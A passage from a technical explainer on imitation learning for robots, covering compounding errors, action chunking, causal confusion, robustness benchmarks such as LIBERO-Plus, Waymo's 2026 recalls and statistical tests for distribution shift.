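Foster and colleagues extend this reasoning to policies with random actions by training with the logarithmic loss, which scores a policy by the probability it gives to each whole demonstration. For a deterministic expert, the expected loss of reward is of order $R\log|\Pi|/n$, where $R$ is the largest total reward in a rollout. If the robot earns one point for completing the task, $R$ is 1 and the horizon has no effect. If it can earn a point at every step, $R$ equals $T$, so the loss grows linearly with $T$, the same rate that DAgger achieves when recovery is easy. The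 researchers also prove that querying the expert during training can't improve on this without further assumptions about the policies.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The expert's policy must be in $\Pi$, a condition called realizability. Bagnell regards it as generally far too strict.
- The same parameters must determine the action at every step. With separate parameters for each step, longer demonstrations don't provide more examples per parameter, and the loss can again grow with $T^2$ when every step earns reward.
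- The expert must be deterministic. If the expert's actions are partly random and every step can earn reward, the loss can also grow quadratically, although a condition similar to easy recovery prevents this.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game. They rescaled total reward so that it did not depend on the length of the task, and found that the learned policies did no worse on longer tasks.

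### Small errors in continuous actions

The argument above relies on the policy choosing exactly the same action as the expert. This is possible with button presses, and the two then remain in the same state. With motor commands, a policy may output 30.01 degrees when the expert chose 30. Small differences like this occur at almost every step, so a bound based on the probability of disagreement is useless. How far the robot drifts from the expert's states depends on the size of the error and whether later movements reduce or amplify it.

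Suppose a robot arm's distance $x$ from the intended path halves at every step if the policy makes no correction. With a correction $u$, the next distance is $0.5x + u$. All the demonstrations stay on the path, where the expert's correction is zero, so they don't show how to respond to a deviation. A network trained on them might learn $u = 0$, which is harmless, but $u = 0.6x$ fits the data equally well and multiplies every deviation by 1.1. If the arm also picks up a new error of 0.01 mm at each step, it is 1.4 metres off the path after 100 steps with $u = 0.6x$, but never more than 0.02 mm off with $u = 0$.

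In this example, an engineer could avoid the problem by making zero the default. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that no default works for every task. They construct pairs of systems that demonstrations can't reliably distinguish, where the correct policy for one system makes the other unstable. Making no correction would be safe on both but fail to imitate the expert. Whatever the learner does, its errors grow exponentially with the horizon on at least one of the systems.

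The theorem holds even though deviations in these systems shrink both without control and under the expert's control. It covers smooth policies that choose one action at a time from the current state and are either deterministic or add the same kind of noise in every state. If the system itself may be unstable, like a pole balanced on a cart, no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

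These results don't contradict those of Foster and colleagues, which require a strong form of agreement with the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee this agreement when a deterministic expert has continuous actions. Their theorem describes worst cases, so it also fits the good results on the walker, even though the walker has continuous actions. They also prove that behaviour cloning works well if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Human operators wobble and correct themselves, so real demonstrations probably have some of this spread.

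### Predicting several actions at once

Most recent robot policies use action chunking. They predict the next $k$ actions from one observation, and the robot executes some or all of them before the policy receives another. Single-step policies, which predict one action from each observation, generally perform much worse.

Zhang and colleagues explain part of the advantage by stability. They call a system stable if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$ such that, for any two starting states and sequences of actions,

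$$\lVert x_t-x'_t\rVert \le C\rho^{t-1}\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{t-1-k}\lVert u_k-u'_k\rVert$$

The influence of an earlier difference in state or action thus shrinks by a factor of $\rho$ at every step. While the robot executes a chunk of actions, it can't react to its own deviations, so it can't amplify them with a harmful reaction, and they shrink because the system is stable.

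In the example of the arm, suppose the policy still responds to a deviation $x$ with a correction of $0.6x$, but predicts that its next three corrections will be $0.3x$, $0.15x$ and $0.075x$. If the arm executes all four corrections, the deviation becomes $1.1x$, $0.85x$, $0.575x$ and then $0.36x$. A single-step policy would have increased it to $1.46x$ over the same four steps. After several such chunks, the deviation is negligible.

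For stable systems, Zhang and colleagues prove that if the robot executes long enough chunks of actions, the error over a whole rollout is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the rollout is. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system and the policy. With long chunks, however, the robot can't respond if someone moves the object halfway through one.

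The theorem's guarantee applies only if the robot executes the chunk, rather than predicting several actions and using only the first. On a difficult simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate, while the number of actions the policy had learned to predict mattered less. The system must also be stable before the policy acts. A robot arm typically meets this condition if the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them.

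Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that executing a chunk without new observations is often unnecessary. They tested delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. The table shows success rates in percent at the best chunk length and delay. Libero-90 is a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, and the others are individual tasks from the Robomimic benchmark.

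| Task | Single-step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

An old observation can help partly because the policy had had less time to leave the expert's path when it was made, so it is closer to the training data. Lazzati and colleagues analysed systems in which deviations need not shrink. In the worst case, a single-step policy's error over $T$ steps grows with $2^T$. With either chunks or delays of $k$ steps, the error is at most of order $(k+1)^{T/k}$ times the error on the demonstrations. For 100 steps, $2^{100}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $k = 10$ gives $11^{10}$, or about 26 billion, and $k = 50$ gives $51^2 = 2{,}601$. These figures are far too pessimistic to predict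 real performance, but they show that a delay can limit compounding as much as a chunk can.

Another reason chunking helps is that human operators pause. When demonstrating how to open a drawer, they reached the handle and waited several steps before pulling. The images during the pause are nearly identical and don't show how long the robot has been waiting, so a single-step policy learns to pull with some probability at each step. A policy that uses an image from before the pause can time the pull. Across Libero-90, the observation from ten steps earlier was the best predictor of an action. However, the tasks where old observations improved prediction most were not generally those where chunking raised success most, so pauses explain only part of the benefit.

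A fixed delay was not enough on Robomimic. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that a chunking policy also acts as an ensemble, a group of models whose combined predictions are more reliable than those of one model. The policy learns to predict each action from the current observation, from the previous one, and so on. In the random-delay test, picking one of these predictions at random at every step recovered most or all of the benefit of chunking.

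The ensemble explanation is incomplete. Averaging the predictions lowered the error on held-out demonstrations, as expected, but this version succeeded on only 42.2% of Tool Hang rollouts. As with the two policies in the 100-step example, prediction error on demonstrations was a poor guide to success.

### Copying a cue instead of its cause

A policy can also have a low error on demonstrations because it relies on a cue that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. Suppose a car's dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light without learning to look for pedestrians. When the policy drives, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so it may never brake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) identified this problem.

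The previous action is an especially common misleading cue. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions a second and brakes once during a 30-second recording. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action is wrong only when the braking starts and when it ends, or 2 errors in 300 decisions (0.7%). When the policy drives the car itself, it repeats its own last action and never starts to brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. The problem can arise even if the previous action isn't an input, because a policy can infer that action from the last few images. Giving a policy more information can therefore make it worse. Lazzati and colleagues observe that policies given a long history of observations usually perform very poorly, though they attribute this to the larger amount of data such policies need.

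In their remedy, De Haan and colleagues first separate the observation into distinct variables. They then train a single policy that can treat any subset of those variables as the possible causes of the expert's actions. Even ten variables have 1,024 subsets, and the researchers use targeted tests to find the right one. These tests involve interaction with the environment, and they validated the method only in fairly simple synthetic settings. The method in the 2020 study of copycat policies needs no interaction during training, but it addresses only reliance on the previous action.

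In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead find misleading variables by choosing the system's starting state, then hide those variables from the policy. Under certain assumptions, their method never hides a variable that influences the expert. They applied it to two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and reaching with an arm. *GABRIL* (2025) guides the policy towards relevant parts of the image using records of where a human demonstrator looked.

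DAgger can correct causal confusion without anyone identifying the misleading cue. When the policy approaches a pedestrian with the brake light off, the expert labels the situation "brake". As these examples accumulate, the light no longer predicts the correct action, and the policy has to use the pedestrian to reduce its training loss.

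## Changes of scene, camera, body and weather in robotics

A robot also encounters changes that its own movements did not cause, such as a bumped camera, low sun on the table, a customer request worded differently, or a worn joint. Such a change can put the robot outside its training data before the policy has made any errors, and the errors that follow can compound.

### Where each change enters the control loop

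Three equations describe one step of control:

$$o_t = g(s_t, c), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, q_t, \ell), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, m)$$

The state $s_t$ holds the positions of the robot and the objects. The function $g$ turns this state into a camera image $o_t$ under viewing conditions $c$, such as the lighting, the surface colours and the camera's position. The policy $\pi$ receives the image, the measured joint angles $q_t$ and the instruction $\ell$, and outputs an action $a_t$. The physics $f$ then produces the next state, which also depends on physical properties $m$, such as mass and friction.

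| Change | Where it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Colours and lighting in $c$ | A new tablecloth, a red lamp |
| Geometry | Camera position in $c$, or object positions in $s_0$ | A bumped camera, a mug on the other side |
| Instruction wording | $\ell$ | "Fetch what I drink coffee from" |
| Starting pose | The robot's part of $s_0$, and so $q_0$ | An arm parked with its elbow bent |
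| Wear and payload | $m$, and sometimes the reading $q_t$ | A loose joint, a heavier tool |
| Simulated and real physics | $f$, and usually $g$ as well | Friction that the simulator sets too high |

A change in appearance doesn't alter the correct movement, so it is a covariate shift. Moving the camera can be worse. In a simple camera model, an object at distance $Z$ and sideways offset $X$ appears $FX/Z$ pixels from the centre of the image, where $F$ is the focal length in pixels. With $F = 500$ and the camera 1 m away, a mug 30 cm to the right appears 150 pixels from the centre. If someone moves the camera back to 1.5 m, the mug appears at 100 pixels, where a mug 20 cm to the right would have appeared before. A policy that relies on this offset alone reaches 10 cm short. For that policy the move is a concept shift, because the same offset now requires a different movement. A policy that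 steers by the gap between gripper and mug in the image is more likely to succeed, since both appear in the same picture.

A change in payload alters how the arm responds to commands. Many arms use a controller whose torque is proportional to the difference between the target angle and the actual one. Suppose this torque is 100 newton metres per radian and the controller already compensates for the arm's own weight. A half-kilogram tool held 0.5 m from a joint, with the arm horizontal, adds a torque of 0.5 × 9.81 × 0.5 = 2.45 newton metres. The joint sags by 0.0245 radians, and the tool hangs 1.2 cm too low. Even if the first image and the first command exactly match those of a demonstration, the movement differs. Wear can also make the inputs inaccurate. If a gear has play in it and the sensor is on the motor's side, the hand's exact position can no longer be calculated from the measured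 angle.

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between the $f$ and $g$ of a simulator and those of the physical robot. An object released at speed $v$ slides a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ here is the acceleration of gravity. At 0.5 m/s it slides 4.2 cm if $\mu$ is 0.3 and 6.4 cm if $\mu$ is 0.2. A policy that learned to push in a simulator with the higher friction will overshoot by about 2 cm on a table with the lower friction. Delays cause errors of similar size. For example, if a stop command takes 50 milliseconds longer to reach the motors than it did in the simulator, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels another 2.5 cm. Contact is especially hard to simulate because small differences in shape or stiffness determine whether a grasp holds.

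Comparing commanded joint angles with measured ones helps locate where a failure began. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *RoboSeed* for a failed rollout of a simulated humanoid. Its hand stayed 20 to 30 cm from the object, while its joints were within 0.01 to 0.06 radians of their targets. An error of 0.06 radians at one joint shifts a hand that is 60 cm from that joint by only 3.6 cm, so the fault was more likely in the policy's commands.

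### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO is a widely used simulated benchmark of 40 manipulation tasks, such as picking up the black bowl next to the cookie box and placing it on a plate. Its standard test closely resembles the demonstrations, and many policies succeed in over 95% of rollouts. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, produced 10,030 variants of these tasks by making seven kinds of change:

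- **Layout:** extra objects from a set of 416, or a target object that has moved or turned.
- **Background:** new textures on the walls or the work surface, from a collection of 950.
- **Light:** different colours, directions, highlights and shadows.
- **Camera:** a third-person camera up to twice as far away, swung round the scene, or turned by 2 to 10 degrees.
- **Starting pose:** initial joint positions shifted by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians (6 to 29 degrees).
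- **Instructions:** added chatter, descriptions in place of names, or extra steps of reasoning.
- **Sensor noise:** blur and other distortions of the image.

OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model from 2024, succeeded on 15.6% of the variants, compared with 76.5% of the unperturbed tasks. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version with a better fine-tuning method, fell from 97.1% to 69.6%. Camera changes reduced OpenVLA to 0.8% and OpenVLA-OFT to 56.4%, and changes of starting pose reduced them to 3.5% and 31.9%. A new background reduced OpenVLA-OFT only to 93.3%.

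These percentages don't predict how often a robot would fail in someone's kitchen. Fei and colleagues filtered the variants and balanced their categories, and the overall score depends on that mix. The categories also differ in severity, since doubling the camera's distance is a much larger change than removing a shadow. A lower score for cameras therefore doesn't by itself show that policies handle viewpoint worse than light.

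### Why the camera and the starting pose matter

The camera test moves only the third-person camera. OpenVLA-OFT also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, which stays mounted as it was in training. The full model scored 56.4% on the camera variants, but a version without the wrist camera scored only 10.4%. Some of the model's apparent tolerance to a new viewpoint therefore comes from the wrist camera.

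The wrist camera also explains part of the good results under new lighting. When Fei and colleagues replaced the third-person image with a black frame, three models that had both cameras still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of rollouts. With both images black, success fell almost to zero. OpenVLA, which has no wrist camera, scored 8.1% on the lighting variants.

A policy can know where an object is in the image and still fail after a camera change. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents w²VLA, a policy that receives a map of the target object's location in each image. For LIBERO-Plus, this map came from the simulator itself, so it was correct. Camera changes still cut success from 88.6% to 9.8%. The paper's explanation is that the policy had learned a link between image locations and arm movements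 that holds only for the training camera.

Tests that change the layout of objects suggest that policies also memorise positions. Several models did nearly as well as before when Fei and colleagues added distracting objects, but much worse when the target had moved. A new starting pose, like a moved target, requires the arm to follow a path that the demonstrations may not contain, but it also changes the joint readings that many policies receive alongside the image.

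Outside a benchmark, several conditions usually change together. Fei and colleagues measured OpenVLA-OFT's success over 2,000 trials for single changes and for pairs. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither of two changes, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one of them, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction is a covariance that is negative exactly when

$$s_{11} < \frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

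For example, if success is 97% with neither change, 60% with the first and 77% with the second, the right-hand side is about 48%. The measured interactions were consistently negative, so pairs of changes reduced success more than the single-change tests predict. Single-change scores therefore probably overestimate how well a robot will perform in a new room, where the light, the table and the camera all differ.

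### Instructions that the policy ignores

Rewording the instructions reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate only a little, to 79.5%, but this may not be because it understands paraphrases. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, success stayed about the same on the set of LIBERO tasks that vary the object and fell substantially only on the set of long tasks.

They also changed the goal, asking for the tomato sauce in a scene where the demonstrations had always picked up the alphabet soup. Success fell nearly to zero because the robot tended to carry out the original task. In training, the scene alone had been enough to predict the right movements, so the policy had learned to make little use of the instruction. This resembles the causal confusion described in the previous section, with the scene as the misleading cue. A high score on reworded instructions is therefore uninformative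 unless another test shows that changing an instruction's meaning changes what the robot does.

### Newer models and their training data

Published scores on LIBERO-Plus had risen considerably by late 2026, but whether they measure generalisation depends on the training data. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful trajectories with their own perturbation software and fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on them. The retrained model scored 92.8% on camera changes, compared with 55.6% for a comparable model without the new data. That improvement is useful to someone building a robot, but the higher score measures performance on kinds of change included in the model's training data.

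| Model | Unperturbed tasks | Camera | Starting pose | All variants | Perturbed demonstrations in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 15.6 | No |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 69.6 | No |
| OpenVLA-OFT, retrained | – | 92.8 | 30.3 | 79.5 | Yes |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 80.0 | No |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 87.8 (reported) | Unclear |

ABot-M0, a VLA model from 2026, provides the clearest evidence of progress. Ma and colleagues trained a version with the language-vision model Qwen3.5-4B on only the standard LIBERO demonstrations, then tested it once on each of the 10,030 variants. It succeeded on 8,027. It scored slightly higher than the retrained OpenVLA-OFT without training on the changes, although it remained far behind on camera changes. Changes in light and background had very little effect, with scores of 94.9% and 94.1%. The researchers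 trained the model only once, so it isn't known how much the scores would vary between training runs.

*ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world action model, which learns to predict future video as well as actions. The paper reports a total score of 87.8%, defined as the number of successes divided by the number of variants, compared with 85.7% for π0.5, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence. But weighting the paper's category scores by the number of variants that Ma and colleagues list for each category gives only 82.8%. The same calculation reproduces the paper's totals for π0.5, ABot-M0 and another model to within 0.1 points. So either ΔWAM's total or at least one of its category scores must be wrong. If the category scores are right, ΔWAM is behind π0.5.

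The paper also leaves unclear which data ΔWAM was trained on. The researchers fine-tuned it on "the official demonstrations", which could mean LIBERO's standard set or the perturbed set that Fei and colleagues built. The standard set is more likely, because ΔWAM scored 60.9% on camera changes, whereas OpenVLA-OFT reached 92.8% after training on such variants. ΔWAM's score of 96.2% on shifted starting poses is harder to interpret. If its training data contained no shifted poses, this is a large improvement on ABot-M0's 60.8%. On layout changes, however, ΔWAM scored 58.4%, well below ABot-M0's 79.1%.

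Scores for the same model can also vary between laboratories. *ΔWAM* lists two sets of scores for π0, an earlier VLA model. The model scored 53.6% overall and 13.8% on camera changes in the original LIBERO-Plus evaluation, but 69.4% and 61.0% in a rerun. The 16-point difference in overall score is larger than the one between OpenVLA-OFT and ABot-M0, so a gap of a few points between models from different papers is weak evidence about their designs.

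A second benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, makes the same seven kinds of change to tasks for two-armed robots. Camera changes are again the weak point. ΔWAM scored 79.3% overall but 19.1% on camera changes, and none of the six models compared exceeded 46% on them. The problem with training data also recurs on the original RoboTwin benchmark. ABot-M0 scored almost as well in randomised scenes (85.1%) as in ordinary ones (85.9%), but the training data included randomised demonstrations, so Ma and colleagues caution that the result doesn't establish generalisation from ordinary scenes.

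### Tests on physical robots

Simulated tests leave out real friction, delays and camera faults, and tests on physical robots are much smaller. Tsagkas and colleagues used a low-cost SO-101 arm to test whether a policy can apply a known skill to a known object in a new combination. In one scenario, the 32 demonstrations showed the arm rotating a carrot by 90 degrees or moving a banana back by 5 cm. They then asked the policy to rotate the banana or move the carrot. They gave each rollout one point for touching the right object, one for performing the right skill and one for completing the task.

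Over four such scenarios, with 48 rollouts of each kind, π0.5 earned 95.8% of the points on the practised pairs and 38.2% on the swapped pairs. A policy that always touches the right object but then does the wrong thing earns 33.3%, and π0.5 behaved roughly this way. When asked to rotate the banana, for example, it typically moved it back. A second policy, OTTER, fell from 93.8% to 30.6% in the same way. The swapped pairs combined familiar words in new ways, but the lighting, camera and objects had not changed.

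The w²VLA policy, which receives the skill and the object as separate inputs, scored 95.1% and 91.7%. When the researchers put three to five extra objects on the table, its score on practised pairs fell by 16.6 points. It failed differently from the other two policies, sometimes closing the gripper in mid-air but still performing the right skill every time. All three policies learned each scenario from very few demonstrations, and π0.5 might separate skills from objects better with more varied data.

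*ΔWAM* includes tests on two physical robots under coloured light, new backgrounds and new layouts. Each score is the average share of a task completed over three trials. When moving ingredients with a dexterous hand, π0.5 scored 0.73 under standard conditions, 0.53 under red light, 0.10 under green light and 0.10 with a new background. The world action model scored 0.63 under standard conditions, 0.73 under red light and 0.60 in each of the other two conditions. When wiping a whiteboard, the world action model fell from 0.80 to 0.20 with the new background. Three trials are too few to rank the models, but falls this large are a reason not to rely on simulated tests of changes in appearance. In the simulated LIBERO-Plus tests, π0.5 had the same success rate, 96.9%, under changed lighting as on the unperturbed tasks.

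### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Driverless taxis encounter floods, roadworks and police officers outside staged tests. A US company that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, announced several recalls in 2026. The filings and press accounts describe what the cars did and what Waymo changed, but they don't compare the conditions with the software's training data, so they can't show whether distribution shift was the cause.

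The first case began on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Because the software had already detected the water, an alarm for unusual inputs would have helped only if it had also made the car stop.

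On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. The company was still developing a final remedy on 6 May. The field for the cause of the defect is blank in the filing.

The second recall, of 3,871 vehicles, concerned construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events in two groups. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software in the Bay Area cars may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or may have failed to recognise the construction zone. Only the second explanation is a failure of perception.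 If the first is right, the software may have identified the cones correctly and still rated the closed lane as safer.

This time Waymo changed the software as well as the operating rules. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June.

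The problem returned in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which describes the company's filing, reports eight incidents involving Waymo cars and closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that three cars had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame and that another had tried to get around a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall on 19 November. It reported no collisions or injuries and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The accounts don't explain why the June update had not prevented the incidents.

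Waymo filed another recall the same day over police hand signals. On 8 May, an officer directing traffic at an intersection had signalled a Waymo car to stop, and TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* confirms that it stopped completely at the line. According to AutoSpies, passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction. The car had recognised the signal but stopped obeying it once the officer was out of view, much as the small aircraft in the previous section hit trees it could no longer see. Waymo finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November.

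## Statistical tests for shift in batches and streams

Waymo learned of its problems from incidents on the road, but a company can also look for distribution shift before anything goes wrong by comparing recent data with older data, for instance once a day. A two-sample test does this for batches by testing whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Stream detectors process one value at a time, usually whether the model's latest prediction was wrong.

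### Reference sample, current sample and threshold

A two-sample test compares a reference sample, such as 10,000 rows of training data, with a current sample, such as yesterday's rows. It computes a single number from the two samples, the test statistic, which is small when they are alike. The statistic is rarely zero even without a shift, because two random samples from the same distribution differ by chance.

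The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if there has been no shift. Engineers choose a significance level $\alpha$, commonly 0.05, and raise an alarm when the p-value is lower. If there has been no shift, a test at the 0.05 level gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real shift, and it depends on the size of the shift and of the samples.

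When no formula gives the threshold for a statistic, engineers can use a permutation test. They pool the two samples, shuffle the rows, split them into groups of the original sizes and recompute the statistic. After 999 shuffles they have 1,000 values, including the original. If the original is among the 50 largest, the p-value is at most 0.05. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains that this controls the false alarm rate exactly, because without a shift every assignment of rows to the two groups is equally likely.

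That reasoning fails if the rows depend on each other. Ten seconds of video from a robot's camera may contain 300 frames, but the frames are nearly identical. A test that treats them as 300 independent observations will raise far too many false alarms.

### One column at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares a single column of numbers. Let $F_{\text{ref}}(z)$ and $F_{\text{cur}}(z)$ be the shares of the two samples that are at or below the value $z$. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

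$$D = \sup_z\,\lvert F_{\text{ref}}(z)-F_{\text{cur}}(z)\rvert$$

Suppose a shop's products fall into three price bands, and the shares of the bands, from cheapest to most expensive, change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The cumulative shares were 0.5, 0.8 and 1 and are now 0.3, 0.6 and 1, so the largest gap between them, $D$, is 0.2. With 1,000 rows in each sample, the 5% threshold is about 0.061, so the test detects a shift. The test only works on values with a natural order, so it doesn't suit a column such as country or brand.

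The population stability index (PSI) has no such restriction. Lenders use it to check whether their customers still resemble those in the data behind a credit model. Both samples are divided among $k$ bins, with $q_j$ the share of the reference sample in bin $j$ and $p_j$ the share of the current one:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{k}(p_j-q_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

For the three price bands this is

$$(-0.2)\ln 0.6 + 0 + 0.2\ln 2 = 0.102 + 0 + 0.139 = 0.24$$

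The result is above 0.2, which *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) calls the standard industry threshold. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes an older rule that treats values between 0.1 and 0.25 as a small change, so the result would not count as substantial under that rule. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) objects that practitioners use such limits without reference to error rates.

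The error rates depend on the sample size. If nothing has changed and the reference sample is very large, PSI multiplied by the number of current rows $m$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. With three bins, about 5% of samples have a PSI above $5.99/m$, which is 0.2 for 30 rows and 0.006 for 1,000. To find a threshold without this approximation, du Pisanie and colleagues simulate many samples of size $m$ from the reference shares and take the value that 5% of the simulated PSIs exceed. PSI is infinite if a bin is empty in one sample but not in the other, so engineers have to merge such bins or add a small count to them.

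In large samples, even a correct threshold leads to alarms about trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues consider a bank whose share of male customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, the standard error of this share is 0.16 percentage points, so the change is more than three standard errors. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, but few bankers would rebuild a model because of this change. The researchers therefore suggest also reporting the overlap, $\sum_j \min(q_j,p_j)$, which doesn't depend on sample size. The overlap is 99.5% for the bank and 80% for the three price bands.

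Neither KS nor PSI can detect a change in how columns combine. Suppose half of a shop's products are premium brands on discount and half are ordinary brands at full price, and the discount later moves from the premium brands to the ordinary ones. Half the products are still premium and half are still discounted, so both statistics are zero for each column, even though no current row matches any reference row.

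### Comparing whole rows

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all columns together. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the definition that Gretton and colleagues introduced:

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{\lVert f\rVert\le 1}\big(\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}f(X)-\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}f(Y)\big)$$

This is the largest difference between the averages of any one function $f$ under the two distributions. A kernel $k(x,y)$, which measures how similar two rows are, determines which functions are allowed. There is no need to search for the best function, because average similarities give the answer directly:

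$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y)$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two independent rows from the reference distribution, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are two from the current one. In practice, engineers average over pairs of different rows in the samples and use a permutation test to set the threshold.

A common kernel is $e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\sigma}$, which is 1 for identical rows and approaches 0 for distant ones. In the brand and discount example, each column is coded as 0 or 1 and $\sigma = 1$. Two rows from the same distribution are identical half the time and differ in both columns otherwise, so their average similarity is $(1+e^{-2})/2 = 0.568$. A reference row and a current row always differ in exactly one column, so their similarity is $e^{-1} = 0.368$. The squared MMD is 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.40, so MMD registers the change that KS and PSI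 miss.

With a kernel like this one, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, but in finite samples the test's power depends on $\sigma$. A very small $\sigma$ makes all different rows count as unrelated, while a very large one makes all rows count as alike. A common compromise is to set $\sigma$ to the median distance between rows. MMD also takes a lot of computation, since two samples of 100,000 rows contain about 20 billion pairs. Random Fourier features avoid comparing pairs by computing a few hundred new numbers for each row, each the cosine of a random weighted sum of the columns. The squared distance between the two samples' averages of these numbers approximates the squared MMD, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of rows.

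A classifier offers another way to compare whole rows. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

1. Label the reference rows 0 and an equal number of current rows 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Raise an alarm if the accuracy is too far above 50% to be chance.

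Without a shift, each of the $n$ test predictions is correct with probability one half. With 1,000 test rows, an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12+\epsilon$, the power is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n}-\tfrac12\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\epsilon^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a true accuracy of 55%, the power is 94% with 1,000 test rows and 41% with 200.

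The drift score for Amazon review histories in the earlier study of adapters used a classifier of this kind. An advantage over MMD is that engineers can look at the rows the classifier most confidently assigns to the current sample, which often reveals what has changed. But the classifier can miss differences that it is too simple or has too little data to learn. Rows used to train it also can't be used in the test, which is why *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers the method unsuitable for small data sets.

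These tests can detect concept shift only if engineers add the true outcome as another column. Adding the model's prediction instead doesn't help, because an unchanged model gives the same predictions for the same inputs.

### Detectors for streams

When outcomes arrive soon after predictions, as clicks do, engineers can monitor the model's errors directly. Three common detectors are Page-Hinkley, DDM and ADWIN. In the examples below, a model's error rate is 10% over its first 1,000 cases and then rises to 30%. Let $x_t$ be 1 if the model is wrong on case $t$ and 0 if it is right.

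The Page-Hinkley test adds up how far recent errors exceed the average so far:

1. Update the average $\bar{x}_t$ of all values up to now.
2. Add $x_t-\bar{x}_t-\delta$ to a running total, where $\delta$ is a small allowance.
3. Record the lowest value that the total has reached.
4. Raise an alarm if the total is now more than $\lambda$ above that lowest value.

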